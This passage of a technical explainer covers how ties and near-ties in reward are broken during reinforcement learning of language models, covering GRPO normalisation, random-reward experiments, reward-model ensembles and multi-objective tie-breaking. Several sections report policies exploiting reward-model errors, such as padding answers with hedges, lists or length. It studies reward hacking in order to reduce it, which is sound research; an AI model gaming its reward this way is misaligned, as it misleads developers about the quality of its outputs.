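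Other methods also recover an update. *Explore Data Left Behind in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (2025) adjusts the sampling temperature on such prompts, so that the responses vary more and may earn different rewards. It reports better average and majority-vote accuracy in maths. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) analyses adding artificial failures to an all-correct group. Adding one failure to eight correct responses gives each correct response an advantage of 0.33, and adding eight raises it to 0.97. The correct responses still all get the same advantage, so they remain tied.

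### How a near-tie becomes a strong push

GRPO gives equally rewarded responses in a group the same advantage, but it magnifies small differences in reward because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The table compares the advantages with and without this division for groups of eight responses, half with one reward and half with the other.

| Rewards | Standard deviation | Advantages with division | Without division |
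|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 0.5 | −1 and +1 | −0.5 and +0.5 |
| 0.800 and 0.801 | 0.0005 | −1 and +1 | −0.0005 and +0.0005 |
| All 0.800 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that with only two responses per group, dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards keeps only the sign of the gap between the two rewards.

Whether this helps depends on how reliable the small gaps are. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) treats each reward as the response's true quality plus noise. When responses are close in true quality, most of the standard deviation is noise, and dividing by it scales that noise up to the size of a real difference in quality. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with a learned reward model, with and without the division. Removing the division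 raised the win rate on a chat benchmark from 57.0% to 61.2%, and the number of distinct answers per prompt from 2.08 to 2.28. The starting model had given 5.28 distinct answers, so most of the lost variety didn't return. The division made little difference in maths with pass-or-fail rewards, which contain no such noise.

*Pref-GRPO* (2025) describes the same problem in image generation. Reward models give similar images nearly identical scores, the division exaggerates the gaps, and the image model learns to exploit spurious differences. In *AlphaBet* (2026), language models trained to forecast events picked the right outcome about as often with the division as without it, but with it their probabilities became overconfident, which a test that recorded only the top choice would not have shown.

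GRPO's division by the standard deviation of rewards magnifies small gaps, but this isn't always harmful. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) trains models to list items that survey respondents might name, and rewards each item by the share who named it. In principle, the division can make a difference of one vote in 40 count as much as a difference of all 40. One run with this reward diverged, but another with a limit on list length trained normally, and the division improved its results. A variant called Dr. GRPO drops the division, which keeps small gaps small, so near-tied responses stay close to their existing odds.

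### Accidents of training

Chance also affects which tied behaviour a model learns. Suppose three of the eight responses in a group are correct, and the model is equally likely to solve the problem by either of two methods. All three correct responses will use the same method one time in four. The update then reinforces only that method, which makes it more common in the next group. Two runs that start from the same model but use different random seeds can therefore drift towards different methods.

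The order in which a program lists actions can also break ties. When several values tie for the largest, the `argmax` function in NumPy, a Python library, returns the position of the first. An agent that uses it to choose actions, and whose value estimates all start at 0, will therefore begin with the first action on the list. Reordering the list would change the agent's behaviour without changing any reward. Choosing at random among tied actions removes this dependence on order.

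For agents that estimate action values, chance also plays a part through when training stops. If the top action in some situation keeps switching, the version that developers deploy depends partly on which update came last. Schaul and colleagues saw frequent changes of top action in their Atari agents. They suggest that these changes help with exploration, since the agents needed less deliberate randomness than developers usually add.

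### Rewards that carry no information

In the 2025 paper *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues trained language models on maths problems with rewards assigned at random, so all responses were tied in expected reward. By the formula above, the best policy under a KL penalty is then the reference policy, and without a penalty every policy is equally good.

Training with random rewards raised the score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, a maths benchmark, by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points when correct answers were rewarded. Models from the Llama and OLMo families gained little or nothing from random rewards. Before training, the Qwen model wrote Python code as part of its reasoning in about 65% of its answers, although it could not run the code. After training with random rewards, it did so in more than 90%. Answers with code were more often correct, so making this existing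 habit more common could raise the score.

Shao and colleagues attribute the change to clipping, a safeguard that stops an update from changing a token's probability too far. A typical limit is 20% in either direction. For a token with a probability of 0.02, the ceiling is 0.024. For a token at 0.85, the ceiling would be 1.02, which is above the maximum probability of 1, so clipping never blocks an increase for that token. Random rewards push probabilities up and down equally often, but clipping blocks only decreases for common tokens, so the model drifts towards what it already tends to write. When the researchers removed clipping, the gains from random rewards disappeared.

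Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain this differently in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, where they argue that the Qwen model had seen the benchmark before. Given the first 60% of a MATH-500 question, it reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, but couldn't do this for a newer benchmark. On freshly generated arithmetic problems, the model improved with correct rewards but not with random ones. A third paper, *Exploration v.s. Exploitation* (2025), agrees that clipping makes a model's outputs more predictable under random rewards, but finds that this alone isn't enough to improve its answers.

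These explanations can both be partly true, since clipping could strengthen a habit that retrieves memorised solutions. Either way, the gain came from something already in the model. The Llama and OLMo results suggest that the same tie-breaker doesn't help when a model's existing habits are less useful.

### Tie-breakers that developers add

Developers can also choose the tie-breaker themselves. Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, trained a reasoning model to follow a requested length, which the prompt states in tokens. The reward is

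1 if the answer is correct (otherwise 0) − α × |requested length − actual length|.

Among correct answers, the one closest to the requested length now scores highest. Xu treats this as a useful example of a small extra reward changing the policy. The resulting model followed length requests closely on maths problems and less closely on other tasks.

The length term is a pure tie-breaker only if it can't outweigh correctness. With α = 0.0003, the value in *L1*, an answer that misses the target by 1,000 tokens loses 0.3. A correct answer that misses by 3,400 tokens scores −0.02, slightly less than a wrong answer of exactly the right length. A smaller α would prevent this, but if GRPO divides by the standard deviation, it wouldn't weaken the length term in groups where all the answers are correct, because α cancels out.

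Aggarwal and Welleck wanted to control length, but a length penalty could easily favour the wrong answer if used as a general way to choose between correct ones. A narrow patch may well be shorter than a general one, and favouring it would make the model worse on later inputs.

A better tie-breaker would be based on the quality that the reward missed. Yazdani and colleagues' item response reward partly does this, since it separates responses with equal rubric points according to which criteria they met. A 4-billion-parameter model trained with it met 1.7 percentage points more of the criteria across four datasets than one trained on rubric points, and 2.8 to 5.6 percentage points more of the hard and very hard criteria. Each figure comes from one training run per method.

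*ConRub-Med* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2026) adds a second judgement for tied medical answers. A language model first scores each answer against about a dozen criteria, giving +1 for correct content, 0 for missing content and −1 for an error. If all eight answers in a group get exactly the same final reward, the method splits them into four pairs. A judge then compares the answers in each pair twice, with their order reversed the second time, and picks the better one each time. The winner receives an advantage of +1 and the loser −1 only if the judge picks the same answer both times.

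In one case, two answers to a question about the radiation dose rate from a neutron source both scored 1.0. The first judge had marked both as meeting all seven criteria. One answer gave the correct result, 2.14 millirem per hour. The other reached the same number but treated it as a rate per second, multiplied it by 3,600 and gave 7,690 millirem per hour. The judge preferred the correct answer regardless of which was shown first. One criterion required the value 2.14, so this false tie came from a scoring error, not a gap in the rubric.

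Exact ties rose from 2.8% of groups in the first pass through the data to 7.7% in the third. The judge compared 3,388 pairs of answers from 847 tied groups. It called 2,923 pairs equal, changed its decision depending on the order of the answers in 314, and gave an invalid reply in 31. It consistently preferred one answer in the remaining 120 pairs, which came from 90 groups. The longer answer won in exactly half of those, so the judge wasn't just choosing by length. The next table shows what the comparisons added to a 4-billion-parameter model.

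| Model | Medical average | General average | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 46.0 | 70.6 | 87.3 |
| Trained without comparing tied answers | 51.5 | 63.0 | 44.4 |
| Trained with comparisons | 51.8 | 74.3 | 74.7 |

The medical average hardly changed. Nearly all of the improvement in the general average came from one of its three benchmarks, instruction following, which rose by 30 points but stayed below its starting level. The 90 groups were 0.6% of the groups in training, and each version had a single training run. Instruction-following scores also ranged from 45 to 83 among earlier versions that differed only in where their criteria came from. The improvement appeared at four successive checkpoints, but all four came from the same run, so a different seed might give a much smaller effect.

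The results also depend on the choice of judge. Qwen3-32B, which Zhu and colleagues used for the results above, found a consistent preference in 11% of tied groups, compared with 31% for GPT-5.1. Some of the pairs that Qwen3-32B rated equal may therefore have been false ties, although clinicians have not checked either judge's preferences.

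## What do ensembles of reward models reveal?

Reward models that are equally accurate on held-out comparisons often give different responses the highest score when there are many to choose from. Developers can observe this with an ensemble, a group of reward models that score the same responses. Disagreement among the members means that the choice of response depends partly on arbitrary details of training, though members that agree may all share the same error. Most research on ensembles measures disagreement on ordinary responses, not on pairs known to be tied.

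### Twenty-five models with nearly equal accuracy

Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained the language model T5 five times at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed. For each of three tasks, they then fine-tuned every copy five times with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models per size and task. Two of the tasks used human preferences, one between summaries of Reddit posts and the other between replies from a helpful assistant. In the third, the models judged whether a news summary was consistent with its article. The table gives average accuracy on held-out data, with the standard deviation across the 25 models in brackets.

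| Parameters | Reddit summaries | Helpful replies | Factual consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 65.8% (0.3) | 66.7% (0.7) | 86.7% (0.9) |
| 770 million | 69.3% (0.7) | 68.5% (0.4) | 88.3% (1.2) |
| 3 billion | 71.4% (0.8) | 69.2% (0.6) | 91.3% (0.5) |

The researchers then tried best-of-n sampling, in which a policy writes n responses to a prompt and a reward model picks the one it scores highest. The next table shows how often two reward models picked the same Reddit summary.

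| Summaries to choose from | 220M, same pretraining seed | 220M, different seeds | 3B, same pretraining seed | 3B, different seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 81% | 86% | 78% |
| 16 | 70% | 45% | 57% | 40% |
| 64 | 59% | 30% | 43% | 26% |

Reward models with different pretraining seeds picked different summaries from the same set of 16 more than half the time. They also picked different helpful replies more than half the time, at every model size. Their agreement on summaries was still well above the 6% expected if they chose at random.

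Near-ties probably explain part of this. If scores are normally distributed, the best two of 16 responses are on average 0.48 standard deviations apart, compared with 1.13 when there are only two responses, so a smaller error can change the winner. But the disagreements weren't all trivial. When a 3-billion-parameter reward model picked the best of 64 summaries, it scored its choices at 2.88 on average, up from 0.67 for a random summary. Models with the same pretraining seed scored those choices at 2.63, and models with other seeds scored them at 2.35, which is only about three quarters of the improvement. Eisenstein and colleagues don't break the disagreements down by margin, so we can't tell how many involved near-ties.

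Picking the highest-scoring response favours responses that one reward model overrates. *Reward Model Underspecification in Language Model Alignment*, an earlier workshop paper by Eisenstein, Berant and colleagues, describes best-of-n sampling as promoting outputs on which reward models are more likely to disagree. Reinforcement learning has a similar effect. While training a policy to summarise Reddit posts, the researchers sampled five summaries per prompt every 2,000 steps and compared how the reward models ranked them. The rankings grew less alike as training went on, especially when the penalty for moving away from the reference policy was weak. By then the policy was writing summaries unlike those in the preference data, so the data constrained their scores less.

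Pretraining seeds matter more than fine-tuning seeds because fine-tuning starts from the features of text the model learned in pretraining. Two reward models built from the same copy of T5 start with the same features and tend to make the same errors when scoring unfamiliar responses. The pretraining seed determined which sample of text each copy was trained on, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the data from that of the starting weights. Fine-tuning seeds still mattered, especially in the largest models, which agreed on the best of 16 summaries only 57% of the time even with a shared pretraining seed.

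### Putting the scores on one scale

Developers have to account for the arbitrary constant in the Bradley-Terry model before combining scores, because each reward model may have a different constant for each prompt. These differences can decide the outcome when developers combine scores by taking the lowest.

Suppose one reward model scores response A at 1.0 and response B at 0, and a second scores A at 0 and B at 0.4. The table shows the effect of adding the same constant to all of the second model's scores for this prompt.

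| Constant added to the second model's scores | Lowest score for A | Lowest score for B | Winner by lowest score | A's lead by average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | Tie | 0.3 |
| +10 | 1.0 | 0 | A | 0.3 |
| −10 | −10 | −9.6 | B | 0.3 |

The second model's preference is the same in every row, but the winner changes when each response is judged by its lowest score. The constant doesn't change the winner by average score, because it raises both responses' averages equally. In ensembles of three or more models, it can also change the winner by median score.

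Eisenstein and colleagues fix the constant by adding a small penalty to the training loss,

η × (r(preferred) + r(rejected))², with η = 0.01.

The penalty is zero when the two scores sum to zero, so a pair with a margin of 3 tends towards scores of 1.5 and −1.5. The factual-consistency models didn't need this penalty because they learned from labels on single summaries, not from comparisons.

The constant also makes disagreement between raw scores hard to interpret. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) trained ten scoring heads on about 50,000 preference pairs. A head is the final layer that turns a model's internal representation of a response into a score. The variance of the ten scores for one response ranged from about 3 to 14 (standard deviations of 1.7 to 3.7), which different constants alone could have produced. They therefore also measured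 the *margin* between the preferred and rejected responses, which the constant doesn't affect. It too varied substantially across heads, so the heads did differ in how much better they rated one response than the other.

These weren't ten separate reward models, however. All the heads used the same frozen copy of Gemma-2B, which the researchers had already partly trained on the preference data. If z is the representation of a response and w a head's weights, that head's margin is

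w · (z_A − z_B).

When the shared model represents two responses identically, every head gives them a margin of zero, whatever its weights, so adding more heads can't reveal a difference between them.

### How pooling breaks some ties and hides others

The simplest rule for pooling an ensemble's scores is to average them. More cautious rules take the lowest score or subtract a penalty for disagreement, such as the standard deviation. The table applies two of these rules to an ensemble with two members. The last two rows show the patches from the earlier example, which pass the same tests although one fails on other inputs.

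| Response | First member | Second member | Mean | Mean minus standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| General patch | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Narrow patch | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The first member scores A 0.4 higher than B, and the second scores B 0.4 higher than A. Averaging turns this disagreement into a tie, and subtracting the standard deviation breaks the tie in favour of B. This cautious rule is designed to favour responses whose scores differ less between members, so its choice doesn't show that B is better. If the first member's ranking is right, the rule has picked the worse response.

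Every rule returns a tie for the two patches, because both members missed the same fault and there is no disagreement to penalise. The tie is false, but the ensemble shows no uncertainty about it.

Banerjee and colleagues scale the penalty for moving away from the reference policy by the variance of each response's score, and leave the average score unchanged. Where the heads disagree, the policy stays closer to its original probabilities, so the reference policy has more influence over disputed near-ties. They prove, for a simplified version with independent normal errors of known size, that the variance-aware policy is no more likely than the ordinary one to end up worse than the reference policy. In a simulated choice among three actions, that risk fell from 39% to 0.15%, but the worst action also had the noisiest score, the case where caution helps most.

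### How much ensembles reduce reward hacking

Reward hacking occurs when a policy earns a high score by exploiting errors in the reward model. The most favourable results for ensembles come from Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They treated the scores of a 7-billion-parameter reward model as the true measure of quality and used them to label pairs of responses. They flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among people, then trained five much smaller reward models on the resulting data. The five started from the same pretrained model and differed only in the starting weights of the scoring head and the order of the data.

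Coste and colleagues compared a single reward model with three ways of combining scores from an ensemble: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. With a single reward model, true quality rose and then fell as selection became stronger. In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 responses, quality did not fall under the lowest-score or variance-penalty rules, but it still fell under the mean when the labels were noisy. Ensembles raised final quality by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones.

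In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules also needed a small KL penalty (weight 0.01) to prevent the decline. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which made the final policy noticeably worse. With noisy labels, the variance among ensemble members grew about 2.5-fold over training when the policy maximised the mean, but only about 20% when the reward included a variance penalty. The policy trained on the mean was evidently moving towards responses that some members overrated.

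Eisenstein and colleagues also found that ensembles helped, but less completely. They used a larger T5 model, trained on the same preferences, to judge the results. When a single 3-billion-parameter reward model picked the best of 64 Reddit summaries, its pick beat the starting policy's summary 85.3% of the time. Averaging the scores of five models with different fine-tuning seeds raised this to 87.3%, and averaging five with different pretraining seeds raised it to 90.0%. How the scores were combined made little difference, and the plain mean was usually the best or close to it.

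The next table shows the larger model's average score for Reddit summaries after reinforcement learning, with a stronger and a weaker KL penalty.

| Reward used in training | 220M, penalty 0.1 | 220M, penalty 0.01 | 3B, penalty 0.1 | 3B, penalty 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | −0.40 | −1.78 | 0.79 | 1.73 |
| Mean of five fine-tuning seeds | −0.39 | −1.31 | 1.07 | 2.36 |
| Mean of five pretraining seeds | −0.37 | −0.82 | 0.96 | 2.37 |

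With the smallest reward models, weakening the penalty made the summaries worse in every case, though less so with the more varied ensemble. With the largest, weakening the penalty improved the scores, and the two kinds of ensemble scored equally well. These figures may be too favourable, because the larger T5 model that scored the summaries was trained on the same data and could share the smaller models' mistakes. Comparisons by a separate language model, PaLM 2, showed more reward hacking.

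The choice of judge probably explains much of the difference between the two papers. In Coste and colleagues' experiment, the 7-billion-parameter model defined quality. If it overvalued long answers, the smaller models would learn to do the same, and this would count as success. Eisenstein and colleagues trained on human preferences and checked the policies' outputs for specific faults. They also trained each policy roughly to convergence at every penalty setting, whereas Coste and colleagues tracked quality during training runs of fixed length.

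*On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) shows more directly how an ensemble can help. In its small simulated environment, an agent earns reward for staying in the inner of two rooms. The researchers learned a reward function from comparisons of the agent's behaviour, froze it, and used it to train a new agent from scratch. With a single reward model, some new agents did much better than the original ones, but almost as many did much worse and earned close to nothing. With an ensemble of five, every new agent did at least as well as the original. Each member learned from a different random resample of the comparisons, and the researchers normalised each member's scores before averaging them.

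The ensemble had hardly changed the original agents' performance. Those agents stayed mostly in the inner room, so the comparisons contained little information about the outer one, and the reward models could assign almost any value there. A newly trained agent might find a spot with a mistakenly high reward and stay in it. Suppose the outer room has 50 such spots, each with a random error whose standard deviation is 1, and the inner room is worth 1.5. A single model rates at least one spot above the inner room 97% of the time. Averaging five models with independent errors reduces this to 2%.

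In a second environment, HalfCheetah, which simulates a running robot, McKinney and colleagues varied how long the original agent trained between rounds of comparisons. More training improved the original agent but made the learned reward worse for new agents, perhaps because the comparisons then contained mostly good behaviour. A reward function can therefore look sound with the agent that trained alongside it and still fail with another. Both environments were simple, and the researchers don't claim that ensembles would solve the problem in larger systems.

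### Errors that every member shares

In the room example, averaging works because the members' errors are independent. Eisenstein and colleagues identified five changes in the policies' outputs that ensembles of differently pretrained models did not prevent. Policies trained to be helpful began to write lists, until lists made up about half of the ensemble policy's replies. About 8% of both the preferred and the rejected replies in the preference data were lists, so the labels showed no obvious preference for them. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied longer passages from the posts. Summaries from policies trained for factual consistency became shorter and left out numbers, which makes factual errors less likely but the summaries less informative.

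Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles represent uncertainty well near the boundary between better and worse responses, but not far from the training data. An ensemble is therefore most informative about near-ties between familiar kinds of response. When a policy starts to produce unfamiliar responses, all the ensemble's members can make the same error with high confidence.

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, prove a matching result for policies trained with a KL penalty. They treat the ensemble's members as random draws from possible training runs. The expected gap in true quality between a policy trained on the members' mean reward and one trained on the average reward over all possible runs shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of members. The policy trained on that overall average is ideal if the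 average equals the true reward, but if every run tends to overvalue the same thing, adding members doesn't remove the error. The paper doesn't test ensembles experimentally.

For true ties, averaging reward models can make a shared bias more decisive, because it reduces the random errors that sometimes outweigh the bias. Suppose two responses are equally good, every reward model adds 0.3 to the longer one's margin, and each model's margin also has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.5. A single model ranks the longer response higher 73% of the time, the mean of five models does so 91% of the time, and the mean of 100 almost always does.

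Using models from different families doesn't guarantee independent errors either. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) rewarded a model for solutions that four evaluators approved of. One evaluator was the model itself, and the others came from the Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. Accuracy on a maths benchmark improved at first, then fell while the evaluators' average reward kept rising. These evaluators were language models answering a question about each solution, not reward models trained on preferences.

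### Biases inherited from the base model

Some shared errors come from the language model that the reward models are built on. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) had ten leading reward models score single-word answers to prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Models built on Llama ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success", higher than models built on Gemma did, while those built on Gemma gave higher ranks to words about relationships, such as "love". The original language models showed the same difference in the probabilities they gave these words.

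To rule out differences in the preference data, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models, built on Llama and Gemma, with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed roughly constant. On a second dataset, around 100,000 comparisons largely removed it. The same number did not close the gap between either model and one built on Qwen, which favoured relationship words even more strongly than Gemma did. Another developer's Llama and Gemma reward models still differed clearly after more than 630,000 comparisons, although their training method was designed to preserve some of the base model's abilities and may have preserved its biases too.

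A question about the greatest thing ever has no correct answer, and preference data are unlikely to determine one. The reward model's preference then depends on its base model, much as a policy's choice between tied responses depends on its reference policy. Five reward models fine-tuned from one copy of Llama would probably all favour "freedom", and their agreement would look like evidence that it is a better answer. An ensemble that also included a reward model built on Gemma could show that the preference comes from the base model. Most of this evidence concerns one-word answers, so it's less clear how much these biases affect the scores of long responses.

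### Current practice and pairs known to be tied

Few developers can afford to pretrain a language model five times. *RewardUQ* (2026), which compares methods for estimating a reward model's uncertainty, describes cheaper approaches. Many ensembles share one pretrained model and vary only the scoring heads or adapters (small sets of added weights). Monte Carlo dropout uses a single network and scores a response several times with different parts switched off at random. *RewardUQ* finds that a model's size and starting point affect the results most, and that much earlier work would have done better to start from models already tuned for scoring responses. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) reports that ensembles and dropout usually help to identify reliable scores, but not consistently across datasets and measures.

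*Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides rare evidence on how reward models score responses known to be equally good. It uses the ties subset of RewardBench 2, whose prompts, such as one asking for a winner at Wimbledon in 2019, can have several correct answers. One reward model scored Novak Djokovic −1.3 and Robert Farah −19.3, although both won titles that year. It scored Jack Sock, who didn't win one, slightly higher than Farah, at −18.8.

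The researchers counted two scores as tied if they differed by no more than a tenth of the spread of scores for the prompt. They assumed that all correct answers to a prompt are equally good and all wrong answers equally bad, which is more doubtful for the wrong ones. They compared a model's ordinary scores with the average of four dropout samples, and with a method that uses the variation among those samples to group responses. Two responses can share a group only if their true scores are likely to be close, and all responses in a group get the same whole-number reward.

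| Reward model | Equal pairs tied, ordinary score | Equal pairs tied, dropout average | Equal pairs tied, grouped | Better answer ahead, ordinary score | Better answer ahead, grouped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 42.4% | 42.2% | 52.5% | 99.2% | 97.4% |
| Skywork V2 | 45.2% | 44.2% | 50.4% | 98.1% | 96.0% |
| GRM | 41.4% | 32.0% | 78.5% | 97.0% | 82.6% |
| ArmoRM | 35.4% | 34.8% | 56.0% | 93.3% | 85.4% |

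Averaging didn't help any of the four models recognise ties, and it made GRM worse at it. Grouping helped all of them, but it also created false ties. For GRM, the share of unequal pairs in which the better answer was clearly ahead fell by 14 percentage points. Dropout samples come from a single trained network, so an ensemble of separately trained models might behave differently.

Viswanathan and colleagues also tested what happens when a reward model breaks ties by a spurious feature. In 80% of the pairs they trained it on, one response was correct and the other incorrect. In the other 20%, the two responses were equally correct or equally incorrect, and the one with more hedging words, such as "possibly", was labelled as better. A policy trained on the raw scores first learned the task, then filled its answers with hedges and became less accurate. A policy trained on grouped scores hedged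 less and kept its accuracy.

In a more realistic test, the researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with each of the four reward models, using two strengths of KL penalty and three seeds per setting. In 10 of 24 comparisons on maths and instruction-following benchmarks, grouping improved the result by more than one standard deviation, and the other 14 showed no clear loss. But in one of those 14, with Skywork V2 and the stronger penalty, a grouped run collapsed on a maths benchmark, so the grouped runs averaged 33.4%, compared with 51.6% for runs trained on the ordinary scores. The benchmarks covered the same kinds of task as the training prompts, so the experiment doesn't show how the policies would behave under a distribution shift.

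## What happens to ties when there are several objectives?

When a system has several objectives, very different outcomes can tie, because training usually combines the objectives into one number before comparing actions. In multi-objective reinforcement learning, the reward is a vector with one number for each objective. A utility function turns the total of these vectors into a single value that reflects what the user wants.

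The simplest utility function is a weighted sum. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) gives the example of a mine that can extract different minerals, with each day's prices as the weights. Suppose one policy returns (10, 0), meaning 10 kilos of the first mineral and none of the second, and another returns (0, 10). Both are worth 5 when the weights are 0.5 and 0.5, but changing the weights to 0.51 and 0.49 makes them worth 5.1 and 4.9, so the best policy is to mine only the first mineral.

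Unlike the two patches that pass the same tests, these policies earn different rewards, which tie only once the utility function combines them. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) makes the related point that a task with one objective has a single best value, even if many policies reach it, whereas a task with several objectives can have many value vectors that might be best, depending on the user.

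### Weights at which the best policy switches

Let w be the weight on the first objective and 1 − w the weight on the second. Two policies with returns (a₁, a₂) and (b₁, b₂) tie when

w = (b₂ − a₂) / ((a₁ − b₁) + (b₂ − a₂)).

If each policy is better on one objective, this weight lies between 0 and 1. For the two mining policies, it is 10/20 = 0.5. The table adds a third policy, which mines both minerals and has a return of (6, 6).

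| Weight on the first mineral | Value of (10, 0) | Value of (0, 10) | Value of (6, 6) | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3 | 7 | 6 | Second mineral only |
| 0.4 | 4 | 6 | 6 | Tie |
| 0.5 | 5 | 5 | 6 | Both minerals |
| 0.6 | 6 | 4 | 6 | Tie |
| 0.7 | 7 | 3 | 6 | First mineral only |

A graph of the best value against the weight consists of straight lines that meet at 0.4 and 0.6. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control* (2025) calls the weights where the slope changes corner weights. At least two policies tie at each corner weight, so weighted sums regularly produce ties. The algorithm in *Sample-Efficient Multi-Objective Learning via Generalized Policy Improvement Prioritization* (2023) searches for good policies by testing corner weights one at a time, which is possible because there are finitely many.

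Few designers will pick a corner weight exactly, but the outcome is also sensitive to small changes when the weight is near a corner. If the weight rises from 0.599 to 0.601, the best value increases by only 0.01, but the mine's output changes from (6, 6) to (10, 0).

A tie can also remove a policy from consideration. Suppose the third policy returned (5, 5) instead. It would be among the best only at a weight of 0.5, where all three policies tie. The survey's definitions allow an algorithm that keeps one best policy for each weight to leave it out, even if the mine's owner would like some of each mineral. If the third policy returned (4, 4), it would not be best at any weight. An owner who still preferred it would have a non-linear utility function.

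### How random tie-breaking can spoil learning

Vamplew, Watkins and colleagues (2024), in *Issues with Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, built a small task with three objectives and the utility function

U = 2 × first − second × third.

From the starting state, the agent moves to state B or state C. In B, one action returns (7, −1, −5) and the other (7, −5, −1). Both have a utility of 14 − 5 = 9. In C, the better action returns (8, −3, −3), with a utility of 7. The agent should therefore go to B, where it can take either action.

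The agent learns a vector of expected rewards for each action and applies the utility function to that vector. If it breaks the tie in B at random, its estimate for going to B approaches the average of the two outcomes, (7, −3, −3), which has a utility of only 5, so it goes to C instead. The next table shows how the estimate's utility depends on the mix of outcomes in the average.

| Share of (7, −1, −5) in the average | Estimate for going to B | Utility | Agent's choice |
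|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | (7, −1, −5) | 9 | B |
| 90% | (7, −1.4, −4.6) | 7.56 | B |
| 75% | (7, −2, −4) | 6 | C |
| 50% | (7, −3, −3) | 5 | C |

The agent prefers B only when one outcome makes up more than about 85% of the average. This explains why intermediate learning rates did worst in the experiments. With a low rate, an estimate near one end of the range stays there for a while, and with a high rate it jumps from one end to the other, but with an intermediate rate it often lands in the middle.

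How wrong the estimate is depends on what the designers want. If each run matters separately, as in treating a patient, every run through B is worth 9, so an estimate of 5 is wrong. If only the average result over many runs matters, as it might for a delivery company, mixing the two actions is worth 5, but always taking the same one would be worth 9.

A weighted sum avoids the problem because it makes the utility of an average equal to the average of the utilities. If two outcomes are both worth 9, every mixture of them is also worth 9, so the estimate for going to B is right however the agent breaks the tie.

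Vamplew and colleagues compared random tie-breaking with two fixed rules, one that always chooses the tied action with the lower number and one that always chooses the tied action with the higher number. They ran 100 trials for each combination of learning rate and amount of exploration. Compared with random tie-breaking, the lower-number rule led to the worse policy, going to C, in 1,493 fewer trials (almost 30% of all trials), and the higher-number rule did so in 1,385 fewer. The lower-number rule had a small unfair advantage because the correct first move had the lower number. But the two rules differ by only 108 trials, so more than 90% of the improvement came from avoiding randomness.

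Fixed rules still failed in every trial at some settings. They settle the choice only when the two estimates are equal, but the estimates keep changing during learning, so the action that looks better may keep switching. Vamplew and colleagues suspect that this switching also mixes the two outcomes. They note that the problem could be worse in deep networks, given how often Schaul and colleagues saw the top action change.

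To test this explanation, they lowered the first reward of one tied action by δ, which reduces its utility by 2δ. With δ = 0.0001 and random tie-breaking, the agent learned the best policy in almost all trials at every setting. The best policy through B is still as far ahead of C as before, so breaking the tie must have helped by reducing mixing in B, because it gave the agent one action to settle on.

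This failure happened during learning, in an environment that never changed, so the experiment isn't evidence about distribution shift. It does show that actions with equal utility can differ considerably on the individual objectives. Suppose that after training, a change in conditions lowers the second objective by 2 for every action. The two tied outcomes become (7, −3, −5) and (7, −7, −1), with utilities of −1 and 7 respectively. Among the agents that went to B, those with the lower-number rule usually settled on the first of these actions, and those with the higher-number rule on the second. The numbering of the actions would therefore usually determine how well these agents did after the change.

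### Using a second objective only to settle ties

Designers can also choose the tie-breaker by ranking the objectives. In a lexicographic ordering, a lower-ranked objective matters only if two options tie on every objective above it, just as the second letters of two words affect their order in a dictionary only if the first letters match.

Learned values are rarely exactly equal, so an agent that ranks its objectives strictly may never use the second one. Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022) therefore add a tolerance, τ, in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*. The agent keeps every action whose estimated value on the first objective is within τ of the best, then does the same with the second objective among the remaining actions, and so on. If several actions remain at the end, their example algorithm picks one at random. Setting τ = 0 gives an earlier method by Gábor,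 Kalmár and Szepesvári (1998).

Suppose actions A and B are both truly worth 10 on the first objective and C is worth 9.93, but the agent estimates A at 10.02, B at 9.99 and C at 9.93. On the second objective, A is worth 0, B is worth 50 and C is worth 60.

| Tolerance | Actions kept after the first objective | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | A |
| 0.05 | A and B | B |
| 0.1 | A, B and C | C |

With no tolerance, an error of 0.03 loses the agent 50 points on the second objective. With a tolerance of 0.1, the agent gives up a little of the first objective for more of the second, which a strict ordering does not allow.

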